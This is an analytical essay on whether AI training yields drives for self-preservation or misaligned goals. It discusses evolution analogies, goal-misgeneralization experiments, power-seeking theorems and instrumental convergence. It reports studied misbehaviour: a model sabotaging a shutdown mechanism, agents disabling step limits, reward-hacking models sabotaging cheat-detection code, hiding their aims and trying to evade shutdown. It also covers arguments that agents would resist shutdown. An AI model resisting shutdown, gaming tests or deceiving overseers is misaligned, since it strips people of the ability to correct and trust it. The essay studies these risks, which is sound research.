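Some reinforcement learning does reward every step. In cart-pole, a standard exercise for students, a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright and receives a reward of 1 for each step until the pole falls. Researchers who teach simulated robots to walk often add an "alive bonus" for each step that the robot stays upright. The robot learns to keep its balance, as they intended. It has no way to represent the computer that runs the simulation, so it can hardly be trying to keep that computer on.

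Language-model agents usually receive a score for the outcome. An agent that fixes a bug in 20 steps gets the same score as one that takes 200. Some developers also limit the number of steps or deduct a little for length. Continuing after the task is finished therefore adds nothing to the score or lowers it, so the agent does best to stop.

An interruption before the task is finished, however, can cost the agent its whole reward. If the environment stops the agent after 15 steps of a 20-step task and the agent cannot change that limit, it can only learn to work faster. But if it can raise the limit or disable the program that would stop it, and the grader checks only the final result, those actions lead to reward. The formula strengthens every action in a successful episode, including ones the developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them. This could help explain why Gemini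 2.5 Pro sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in an apparent attempt to finish its task, although that experiment did not examine how the model learned to do so. Developers who notice such actions can score those episodes as failures, and the formula then weakens the behaviour.

Training agents on longer tasks could bring back rewards that accumulate with each step. If developers trained an agent to run a simulated shop and scored it on total profit, each extra day in business would normally add to its reward. If a company trained a companion chatbot and scored it on the length of its conversations, training would strengthen whatever kept people talking, perhaps ending every reply with a question or responding sadly to a goodbye. The chatbot would learn to prolong conversations, which is different from prolonging its own operation.

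AI companies publish little about the rewards they use, so outsiders can't tell how common such designs are. Outcome scores appear to be the norm for language models, which supports Drexler's claim about the default. But that default is fragile, because it depends on which actions an environment allows and what its grader checks.

### The two processes compared

Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a more efficient form of the trial and error behind evolution. He borrows the phrase "selection by consequences" from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that successful responses become more frequent and unsuccessful ones fade. The covariance calculation supports this comparison, but reinforcement learning and evolution differ in several ways that affect whether they favour survival.

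| | Natural selection | Training a model |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, across many organisms at once | A model's parameters and the actions it tries; developers also vary designs, data and methods |
| What counts as success | The offspring an organism leaves in its lifetime | Accurate prediction of text, or reward within an episode |
| How credit is assigned | An organism's genes succeed or fail together, and useful ones spread over generations | The gradient gives each parameter its own adjustment |
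| What a failure adds | Nothing to the next generation | Often an adjustment that improves later attempts |
| What later versions inherit | Genes, but not what the organism learned | The parameters, including everything training has changed |
| Who sets the criterion | Nobody; it follows from the surroundings | Developers, who can change it |

The training algorithm calculates a separate adjustment for each of perhaps billions of parameters, which natural selection cannot do for genes. But when a reward arrives only at the end of an episode, the basic formula gives the same credit to a useful move and a pointless one, so it takes many episodes to tell them apart.

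Programmers also decide whether an agent can receive credit for something that happens after its removal. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines teams of agents that share a reward. Suppose one robot holds a door open for its teammates, an enemy destroys the robot, and the team wins a few steps later. The robot has left the environment, so it doesn't observe the victory or receive its share of the reward. The paper calls the problem of crediting such an agent *posthumous credit assignment*. One remedy keeps the lost agent in a dummy "absorbing state" until the episode ends so it can still receive the reward, but the paper finds practical and theoretical problems with this approach.

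Natural selection can favor honeybees that die defending the nest because the relatives they protect share many of their genes. In AI training, a programmer has to build in an equivalent incentive for self-sacrifice. Otherwise, agents may learn to protect themselves at their team's expense, because each agent's reward stops when it leaves the training episode.

The way AI systems pass on knowledge weakens another reason for an individual to last. Much of what an old elephant knows about water holes is lost when she dies unless others have learned it from her. Drexler contrasts this with fleet learning, in which many running copies of a system share updates based on their combined experience. Any one copy can stop without that knowledge being lost. Useful designs also spread between unrelated AI systems when researchers publish them, whereas bats cannot inherit birds' wings.

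Drexler and Heylighen see the greatest difference in the criterion for success. Developers and users favour useful systems, so both writers expect AI to become pleasing rather than competitive. Drexler worries that such systems will give people what they appear to want in ways that harm them, and Heylighen worries that they will encourage users' delusions. Usefulness does separate AI from wild animals, but Heylighen goes too far when he says that nothing in the learning algorithms could induce a desire for control, because an algorithm that strengthens whatever earns reward will strengthen control over an episode if control earns reward. Whether that would amount to a desire depends on what having a goal requires.

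### Whether real goals need a body that maintains itself

Heylighen's deeper argument is that value begins with *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An organism constantly rebuilds its own parts from food and other resources, and it dies if this process stops. Because the process can easily fail, some conditions are good for the organism and others are bad for it. He uses this to explain why a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, while a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself.

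AI systems are *allopoietic*, meaning they produce something other than themselves, such as the answer to a question. Heylighen also calls them *allotelic*, because their goals come from someone else. A language model does nothing between inputs, and its parameters normally stay fixed after training. If an insult leads it to write that it feels anxious, the only trace is in the record of that conversation. Heylighen thinks a robot body would not change this, because metal and plastic do not need the constant rebuilding that living tissue does. He doesn't rule out an artificial system that maintains itself as an organism does, but he thinks engineers are not yet ready to build one.

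Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, argue that only a living, self-maintaining body can be a subject of experience. They imagine an AI that begs to stay on while it competes with a premature baby's incubator for the only plug, and they conclude that it is permissible to unplug the AI. Their case relies on a form of idealism, the view that experience is more fundamental than matter, which many philosophers reject. Even if they are right, they have shown only that people may unplug the AI. An agent with control of a computer might still interfere when people tried to do so.

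The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that "goal" means different things for evolved creatures, which have lasting drives tied to a sense of self, and for digital systems, which have narrow targets that depend on context. He makes a similar distinction about deception. A moth with misleading wing markings does not intend to deceive, but genes for the markings spread when they fool predators. A deployed language model is different, he says, because its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

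That may be true of a trained model, but it is less true during training. If a model fools a grader and receives a high reward, the update makes the same trick more likely. This feedback loop closely resembles the one that spread the moth's markings, except that it spreads a behaviour within one model rather than genes through a population. The loop can work even if the model has no interests of its own.

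People who worry about AI risk often reply that behaviour matters more than the nature of the goal. Boudry quotes the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, defending talk of an AI's drives and motivations as "useful and predictive". He answers that the group assumes such talk is the only way to make sense of AI behaviour. He also says the group overlooks whether any one system's goals are coherent enough to treat it as a single agent.

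Researchers can test whether a model's preferences stay coherent over time without settling what counts as a real goal. A commenter on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* restates the sceptics' claim in these terms, saying that language models don't seem to have such preferences unless a prompt or scaffold is designed to give them some. This is a fair description of a chatbot without such a prompt or scaffold, but developers now build scaffolds to make agents stick to a goal through a long task.

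A heat-seeking missile has no metabolism and no stake in what happens, yet it corrects its course when its target turns. Boudry himself acknowledges that a virus can do great damage without wanting to kill anyone, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Self-maintenance may explain why animals have drives of their own, and it may matter to whether an AI can suffer. But an AI agent's lack of self-maintenance is a poor basis for predicting that it will never resist shutdown, because a tendency rewarded in training could be enough to make it resist.

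## What human evolution suggests about the goals training produces

Behaviour that earned reward in training can have quite different results once circumstances change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think human evolution shows how large the difference can become. They make the case in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and supplement it with the online *Resources for Chapter 4*.

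### The argument from evolution

The argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection favoured variants that raised inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced do not, as a rule, want inclusive fitness. They want food, sex, status and company, which usually accompanied fitness in the conditions their ancestors lived in.
3. Once people were clever enough to change those conditions, they found ways to satisfy their wants that did little for fitness, such as sweets and contraceptives.
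4. Training resembles natural selection in that it strengthens whatever produces good scores, and developers do not choose the mechanism inside the model that produces them.
5. A trained AI may therefore come to want things that accompanied high scores in training, and may pursue them in ways its developers dislike once it has new options.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why selection would produce such stand-ins. A squirrel that hid nuts because it wanted descendants would need to understand winter, hunger and breeding. Squirrels had to survive winters long before any of them could have had a brain capable of that, and an urge to bury nuts was much easier for selection to find. The urge works, though not very well, since squirrels seem to lose upwards of 70 per cent of what they hide. Beavers plug holes when they hear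 running water, and ignore a visible leak if an experimenter has silenced it.

Natural selection could produce a taste for sugar more easily than a concept of nutrition, because a few genes could connect sweetness to pleasure, while a concept of nutrition would have required many more. Sweetness was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for fitness. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the mismatch between the proxy and what it stood for was small at first but became large when people invented fast food.

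Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly making small adjustments to its parameters. Their main example is flattery. Developers wanted helpful models, but users often rewarded flattering answers, and some models kept flattering people who were losing touch with reality. The training data could not determine which aim the model should learn, because "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped" often earn the same score.

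Another page of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, gives reasons to expect an AI to have wants at all. Someone who keeps looking for a better way to chip a hand axe will usually make a better axe than someone who gives up, even if neither is thinking about descendants. An AI may need similar persistence to cure a difficult disease, and training on hard tasks would strengthen that persistence even if it isn't directed at quite the right target.

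If they are right, an AI's goals would arise as proxies, as evolved drives did, but need not resemble those drives in content. A language model does not need calories, for example, so its training would give it no taste for sugar. In its training, reward accompanies things like a user's approval, a passed test or a finished task. A drive to survive would arise in this way only if staying switched on regularly accompanied reward, as it did for the agent that learned to avoid a door. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect AI goals to look pointless and alien to us, which is very different from predicting a machine that feels hunger or jealousy.

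### Whether evolution failed

Jacob Cannell accepts most of these facts about people but denies that they describe a failure. The subtitle of his essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* refers to Soares's term for a feared moment when an AI's abilities extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Cannell measures evolution's success by how many copies of human genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well by this measure as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually broke the connection between wants and reproduction, we should find the ruins of species that became clever and then died out. He also points out that some people care about their bloodline, as noble families did, and that genes for this wish would spread if other drives stopped producing children.

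The missing ruins are weak evidence, because we know of only one species that has reached that stage, and it did so recently. Commenters on the essay also object to Cannell's measure, because natural selection favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, which need not make the population larger.

Selection can favour a trait that leads to extinction. Suppose each animal has one parent, and carriers of a genetic variant always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers but also foul the water that everyone drinks. Non-carriers leave 2 offspring each when carriers are very rare, but this number falls steadily towards 0.8 as carriers take over. The variant keeps spreading because carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers. Once about nine animals in ten carry it, the population starts to shrink. When all of them carry it, each leaves only 0.88 offspring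 on average, and the population eventually dies out.

Cannell replies that groups and species compete too, so a variant that destroys its population eventually disappears with it. This does happen, but his critics answer that far more selection takes place within species than between them. Cannell also says his conclusion holds under any reasonable measure, since humans are plainly not an evolutionary failure.

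Soares responds by separating what people want from how well their genes have spread. Most parents love their children, but few would love them less if the children somehow had no genes. Hardly anyone would agree to die and be replaced by someone who would spread their genes more efficiently. Soares concludes that people can care a great deal about their children without caring about genetic fitness. He also claims, more controversially, that the future would go badly if an AI valued human good only in the way that people value fitness.

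*Have we really forsaken natural selection* argues, much as Cannell does, that humanity is doing astonishingly well by the standard of natural selection, though not as well as creatures obsessed with the survival of their species might. It isn't clear that a stronger wish for descendants would have produced more of them. Curiosity and ambition helped produce modern farming and medicine, which keep billions of people alive.

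These replies show that proxies can serve a criterion well for a long time, but not that the creatures adopted the criterion as a goal. The argument about AI depends on that difference. A model could please its users for years because approval and real help usually go together. We could predict little from its record about what it would do when it found a way to get one without the other.

### Whether fitness was ever a goal

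Another objection is that fitness measures selection and was never a target. The traits that raise it keep changing. Some bacteria, for example, make a toxin to kill their rivals and an antidote to protect themselves. Once only bacteria with the antidote remain, the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours those that stop making it. The antidote is then a waste too. When most of the population has lost the antidote, bacteria that make both have an advantage again.

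Critics of the evolutionary argument think that an AI's goals could turn out closer to its training objective than people's goals are to fitness, because a developer who trains a program to recognise cats, for example, rewards the same thing throughout. They add that people still mostly pursue what selection favoured in their ancestors. Foragers tended to have small families and farmers large ones, and people limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. On this view, a preference for few children in a modern city may be an old response to circumstances rather than a failure of evolved drives.

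But old drives can still produce very new behaviour. People have always feared disease, but this fear led them to eradicate smallpox only in the last century. Unlike the blink reflex, curiosity and the fear of death don't dictate a specific response, so people's behaviour can change abruptly when they learn something. Such changes can be good, as the eradication of smallpox was. The objection is therefore consistent with the modest conclusion that a process which selects by one criterion can produce agents with other goals. It does more to weaken the stronger claim that the gap between the criterion and the goals will be enormous by default, because that claim treats human history as a long and steady push towards a single target.

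### Learning within a lifetime

Genes also build a brain that learns afresh in each life; they do not contain a person's adult goals. For this reason, Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the genome to an AI's code, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, and the adult to the trained model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can.) In this comparison, engineers do evolution's job by writing the code, so evolution has no counterpart inside the training run.

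In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope compares natural selection with learning in the brain. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, while natural selection alters the genome once. In most species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass much more of it on, and Pope thinks this explains why our abilities grew so suddenly. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned survived, culture would still have advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes. He expects no comparable jump in AI from the same cause, because developers do not train a model billions of times over and delete it after each attempt.

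He also argues that no individual "trained" on the savannah and then met the modern world. A child in Seoul learns from the start with rewards and experiences that no forager had. He therefore counts ancestral and modern people as separate training runs. On this view, the fall in fertility shows that a new brain raised on different data behaves differently, but not what a finished model will do in a situation that was missing from its training.

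This is a strong point against using birth rates as evidence about deployed models. It is weaker against the example of sugar, because the liking for sweetness is largely inborn. Learning within a lifetime also produces proxies. A pupil whose parents praise her for good marks may come to care about marks more than about the subject. Byrnes expects that giving a system the intended goals will be very difficult whichever comparison is right, and he does not claim that his makes AI safe.

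Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thinks Pope goes too far in telling forecasters not to cite evolution at all. Mowshowitz argues that explaining one episode in human history is not a reason to discard everything else we might learn from evolution. Pope replies that Mowshowitz misunderstood him, and that he was objecting both to using the human jump in ability as evidence for a similar jump in AI and to attempts to rescue evolution as a guide to other parts of AI development.

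*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes a middle position that Byrnes later suggested. He imagines a designer called "Ev" who sets up the starting conditions of humanity and then goes away for 100,000 years. The comparison seems to fit AI better the longer a system learns without anyone checking on it, and it fits poorly where developers test a model every week and change the training when they dislike the results.

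*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, emphasises the control developers have over training. Breeders choose which dogs have puppies, much as developers choose a model's data and rewards, and few breeds now attack people unprompted. The essay does not treat dogs as proof that AI will be safe, because extremely intelligent dogs might decide to replace us with owners who had more time to play.

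The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from how much information gradient descent can store in a model. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that natural selection had to fit the instructions for a human being into about 750 megabytes of DNA. They suggest that making people real friends was a compact way for genes to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent has far more room, so it can train a model to seem friendly in thousands of conversations without making it a friend. The selective-breeding essay argues that the same capacity lets a model learn what its developers mean by good behaviour, which no dog's genome could encode. But it concedes that a model can know a code of conduct thoroughly and still behave like a villain, so storage capacity does not determine which of a model's concepts will guide its actions.

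### Reward and what a model wants

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes a different assumption, that a model trained with rewards will want reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In his example, where the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway, while an agent that had come to want pizza would eat it and ignore the reward.

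Like Drexler, Turner treats reward as something that adjusts a model's parameters, so he does not expect training with reward to produce agents that optimise for it. The agent need not represent the reward or even be able to detect it. A partial parallel is a person who refuses heroin because they know it would feel wonderful.

In 2023 Turner added a note that limits the claim to *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which strengthen successful actions directly, without having the agent plan by predicting the results of its actions. Some other programs do search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and it is natural to call reward their target. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A language model that can reason about its own training could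 also work out that a grader exists and aim to satisfy it. If that earned higher scores, the usual update would strengthen the habit.

Turner has also distinguished his claim from *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, a coding model might write the expected answers into its program so that the tests pass. This doesn't show that the model wants reward for its own sake.

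Turner's claim supports part of the argument from evolution, since both imply that a system need not adopt the criterion that shaped it as its goal. But Yudkowsky and Soares stress how unpredictable the system's goals are, while Turner's view suggests predicting them from the behaviour that training strengthened, which researchers can examine.

### Experiments on learned proxies

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, each with the coin at the far right. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dealt skilfully with the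 obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

This could happen because fetching the coin and running to the end earned the same reward on every training level, so no update could favour one over the other. Suppose a coin is worth 1 and lies somewhere else in 2 per cent of the levels. Running to the end still earns at least 0.98 per level on average, at most 0.02 less than fetching the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that even this small share of varied levels noticeably reduced the mistake.

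They found the same pattern in a maze where the cheese always lay in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In a third game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agent collected more than it could use. Keys were useful only for opening chests, so this agent comes closest to the evolutionary story, in which something that once helped with reproduction becomes attractive in itself.

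These were small networks in simple games, and they may have had habits rather than goals. An agent that earned its rewards by running right and then keeps running right is, in one sense, consistent. It is mistaken only by the standard of what its developers intended, and they could not have discovered from its excellent training score that it had learned something else.

### What language models learn from rewarded shortcuts

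A language model already knows a lot about human behaviour when its reward training starts, and this changes what it can learn from a shortcut. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment*, although they trained the model to imitate examples and did not use reward. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

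Rewarded shortcuts do not always spread so far. In an appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on records of a model that had cheated on coding tasks. The trained model scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment, the same as a comparison model that had not learned to cheat. Suspecting a subtler effect, the researchers ran three further tests for deception and concluded that the training did cause some misaligned behaviour. They also found that a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity they had linked to misaligned answers, was more active in the model that had learned to cheat, even on the questions it answered acceptably.

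Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used more harmless material in *School of Reward Hacks*. They collected over a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting a flawed scoring method on small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function, and trained several models to imitate them. The models went on to exploit scoring methods in new settings. They preferred less knowledgeable graders, and when asked to write a reward function for themselves, they wrote one that gave high rewards. GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies about becoming a dictator and tried to evade shutdown, although the examples contained nothing of the kind.

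A preference for ignorant graders comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. It suggests that a model can learn something like a general interest in high scores, which the agent in CoinRun could not do. It doesn't refute Turner, because he was writing about reinforcement learning and these models learned by imitating examples.

The most realistic of these experiments appears in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made it look as if every test had passed. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave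 in other ways that no reward had directly encouraged. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses contained private reasoning about hiding its real aims.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

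This result would be very hard to explain from reward alone, because the cheating earned the same reward with or without permission. The model's knowledge of people probably affects what it learns from its own conduct. In human writing, someone who cheats against instructions often does other bad things, while someone who bluffs at poker may be honest after the game. The researchers had given their model knowledge of the tricks and chosen tasks on which they worked, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in commercial training.

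### The conclusions without the comparison

The experiments establish that a system can score perfectly on its training objective and competently pursue something else when conditions change. They also show that an agent can remain attracted to something that was useful only as a means, even after it stops being useful. These conclusions don't rely on comparing training with evolution, so they don't depend on whether evolution has a goal or on how many humans there are.

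The experiments give less support to the idea that developers cannot do much about the problem. Adding a few varied levels helped in CoinRun, and changing the wording helped at Anthropic. Both remedies required the researchers to know which shortcut they were dealing with, and developers of a new system may not know that. The experiments also do not show that the gap between objective and goal widens as a system becomes more intelligent, which is the alarming part of the human story. Yudkowsky and Soares still base that claim heavily on what one species did after it became intelligent.

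The language-model results also count against part of their prediction, because what GPT-4.1 produced after learning to cheat was not alien. Dreams of dictatorship are familiar from human history and fiction, and the model presumably learned them from human text. A model could also acquire a fear of death from human text, even if training never rewarded it for staying alive.

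## Self-preservation and copying as means to other goals

An AI system could try to stay on because doing so helps it reach another goal, even if it has no fear of death and training never rewarded it for staying on. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a harmless goal could have this effect, using the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that unless its designers take great care, a powerful enough chess robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, and will break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the core of the argument, which is that a robot that wants to play good chess should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off.

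Bostrom generalised the argument. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons. We might therefore predict some of what a very intelligent system would do even if we know almost nothing about its final goal.

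Russell's coffee-fetching robot is the best-known example of self-preservation as a means to another goal. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, describes the robot crossing a street on the way and avoiding a truck, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. A survival instinct helps keep people alive while they pursue other things. The robot also has to survive, but it can do so by planning. Russell's reply to Zador and LeCun therefore works only if the robot plans ahead and is trying to get the coffee.

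### What staying on is worth

Suppose a task is worth V to a system. It will succeed with probability 0.9 if the system keeps running, and with probability 0.3 if the system stops, because someone else might finish it. Continuing is then worth

0.9V − 0.3V = 0.6V

Once the task is done, the system has V whether it runs or not, so continuing is worth nothing.

The value of staying on therefore depends on the alternatives. If a capable colleague would finish the task with probability 0.85, continuing is worth only 0.05V. If the system would lose more than it gains by resisting shutdown, for instance because it also values obeying its operators, it does better to stop. But the value may not fall to zero. If a system is 99 per cent sure it has finished, the 1 per cent chance that work remains makes continuing worth 0.006V. That is very little, but a system that would lose nothing by continuing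 would have no reason to give it up.

The calculation also assumes that the system knows the task is worth doing. Suppose the coffee is worth V if the person still wants it and −V if she doesn't, and the robot thinks she wants it with probability q. Continuing is then worth 0.6V × (2q − 1), which is negative when q is below 0.5. If she reaches for the off switch, she may have seen a child in the robot's path, and the robot should lower q. For this reason, Russell and his collaborators have proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would let a person switch it off as long as it thought she knew better. It would lose this reason to let her if it became certain of her wishes or concluded that she often made mistakes.

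### The power-seeking theorems

Each of these examples starts with a particular task, but in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove something about goals in general. They used *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent's actions affect which state it moves to next, and a reward function gives each state a number. An *optimal policy* is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

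A small tree shows the main idea. An agent can switch itself off or enter a room, and from the room it can go on to A, B or C:

start → off

start → room → A, B or C

The agent stays permanently in whichever of the four end states it reaches, and it cares about its long-run average reward, so the steps on the way don't matter. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. In six of them, "off" has the highest reward and the agent switches itself off. In the other 18, it enters the room. Entering the room is best three times as often because swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for A, B or C turns each case where "off" is best into three where the room is best. With 99 end states beyond the room instead of three, "off" would be best in only one case in a hundred.

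The theorem's claim that "most reward functions" favour keeping options open is based on counting rearrangements like these. An agent's *power* in a state is roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75, while "off" alone averages 0.5. The room therefore gives the agent more power, and an optimal agent usually enters it. Turner and colleagues prove that the symmetries they need exist in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent.

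The proof assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends this as a reasonable way to formalise "highly intelligent", but makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. The theorem also counts all the rearrangements equally, but developers do not choose rewards at random. If they reward a model for stopping when asked, they have deliberately chosen one of the six orders, and the other 18 don't matter.

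The count also depends on how the tree is drawn. An agent might be able to switch off immediately, after saving its work, or after warning a colleague. If its rewards distinguish between these, there are three end states in which it is off and three in which it is on, so the states in which it stays on are no longer a majority. Whether real agents have goals that distinguish between ways of stopping depends on the agents, and no theorem about trees can settle it.

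*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes how Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the argument to goals that an agent learns. Many goals can be compatible with the same training rewards, and Krakovna and Kramár argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This version is closer to how developers make AI, but it still needs assumptions about which of these goals training tends to produce. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Turner also has a reservation, since he came to argue that trained models do not generally aim at reward.

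### Random desires and survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical result from similar assumptions. He imagines a perfectly rational agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He gives each possible outcome a random number for how much she wants it. No outcome has an advantage beforehand, and we can't infer how much she wants one outcome from how much she wants another.

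In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, because for every set of desires that makes staying on better than shutting down, a corresponding set makes shutting down better by the same amount. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the majority in the tree came from having three end states beyond the room and only one at "off".

Gallow also finds that an agent with random desires tends to favour choices that lead to more choices. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 0.8, since four of the five prizes come later.

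But having more choices can conflict with staying alive. In another of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette. So, other things being equal, a Sia with random desires who can commit herself to a plan will probably play.

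Random desires also favour acts that leave less to chance when Sia has three or more options. A gamble averages over several outcomes, so it is less likely than a certain outcome to be either the best or the worst option. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes and 0.5 for a lottery among four equally likely ones. He sees no general link between leaving less to chance and survival. If Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, keeping her alive might leave more to chance than ending her life.

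He finds better support for Bostrom's claim that agents will preserve their goals. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make her choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping her desires and getting *b*, and changing her desires and getting *a*. If her current desires for these outcomes are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the probability that the best outcome is one where she keeps her desires is two in three.

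These results count against predicting that an AI will want to survive merely because it is intelligent. They count much less against predicting that a robot with a known, unfinished task will want to survive. Gallow assumes random desires to test Bostrom's argument, and he thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. If we know that a robot wants to deliver coffee, we don't need to average over robots with other desires.

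### From a useful means to a pursued one

Several philosophers have questioned whether an agent will do something just because it would help the agent. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. A robot sent to fetch milk as soon as possible would be foolish to spend a year acquiring resources first.

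Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments for catastrophe need the much stronger claim that many agents would seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the general point and compare AI with states, which seek power but may still give some weight to the welfare of people in other states.

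To support his view, Thorstad gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows the model could recognise an unacceptable means, which a simpler program could not. But what a model writes in a chat is weak evidence of how it acts as an agent, as Anthropic found with the model that behaved well in conversation but misbehaved on tasks. Thorstad's distinction between a small act, such as ignoring a request to stop, and a very large one is more useful than his example. The 0.6V calculation supports only the small act unless the system cares about almost nothing else.

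*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means for survival to "promote" a goal. In the calculation above, survival promotes the goal by raising the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.9. The paper considers accounts of this kind, and others based on how well an act fits a goal, and argues that neither kind supports the dangerous version of instrumental convergence.

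Another criticism is that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, as Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, and an agent that has given up a goal no longer has it. They may well be right about what rationality requires, but developers need to predict behaviour. A system that chooses actions by their expected effect on its current task would predict that losing the task as a goal makes success less likely, and would count this against the change, whether or not it would be irrational to do otherwise.

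### How a means differs from an evolved drive

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, likens instrumental goals to human and animal drives because an agent acts on both unless something explicitly opposes them. But new information can remove an instrumental goal while leaving a drive in place. A hungry woman who learns that her dinner is poisoned won't eat it but is still hungry, whereas a robot that avoids trucks only so that it can deliver coffee has no reason to avoid them once it learns that someone else has delivered it.

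An agent can also give up an instrumental goal without reluctance. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the weaker one may destroy itself so that the stronger can take over. If a system has a 0.9 chance of finishing its task, but stopping would free enough computing power to give another system a 0.95 chance, it should stop. Honeybees also give up their lives for the nest, but only because selection built that response over many generations, whereas an AI could decide to do so in a moment, for another system that shares only its task.

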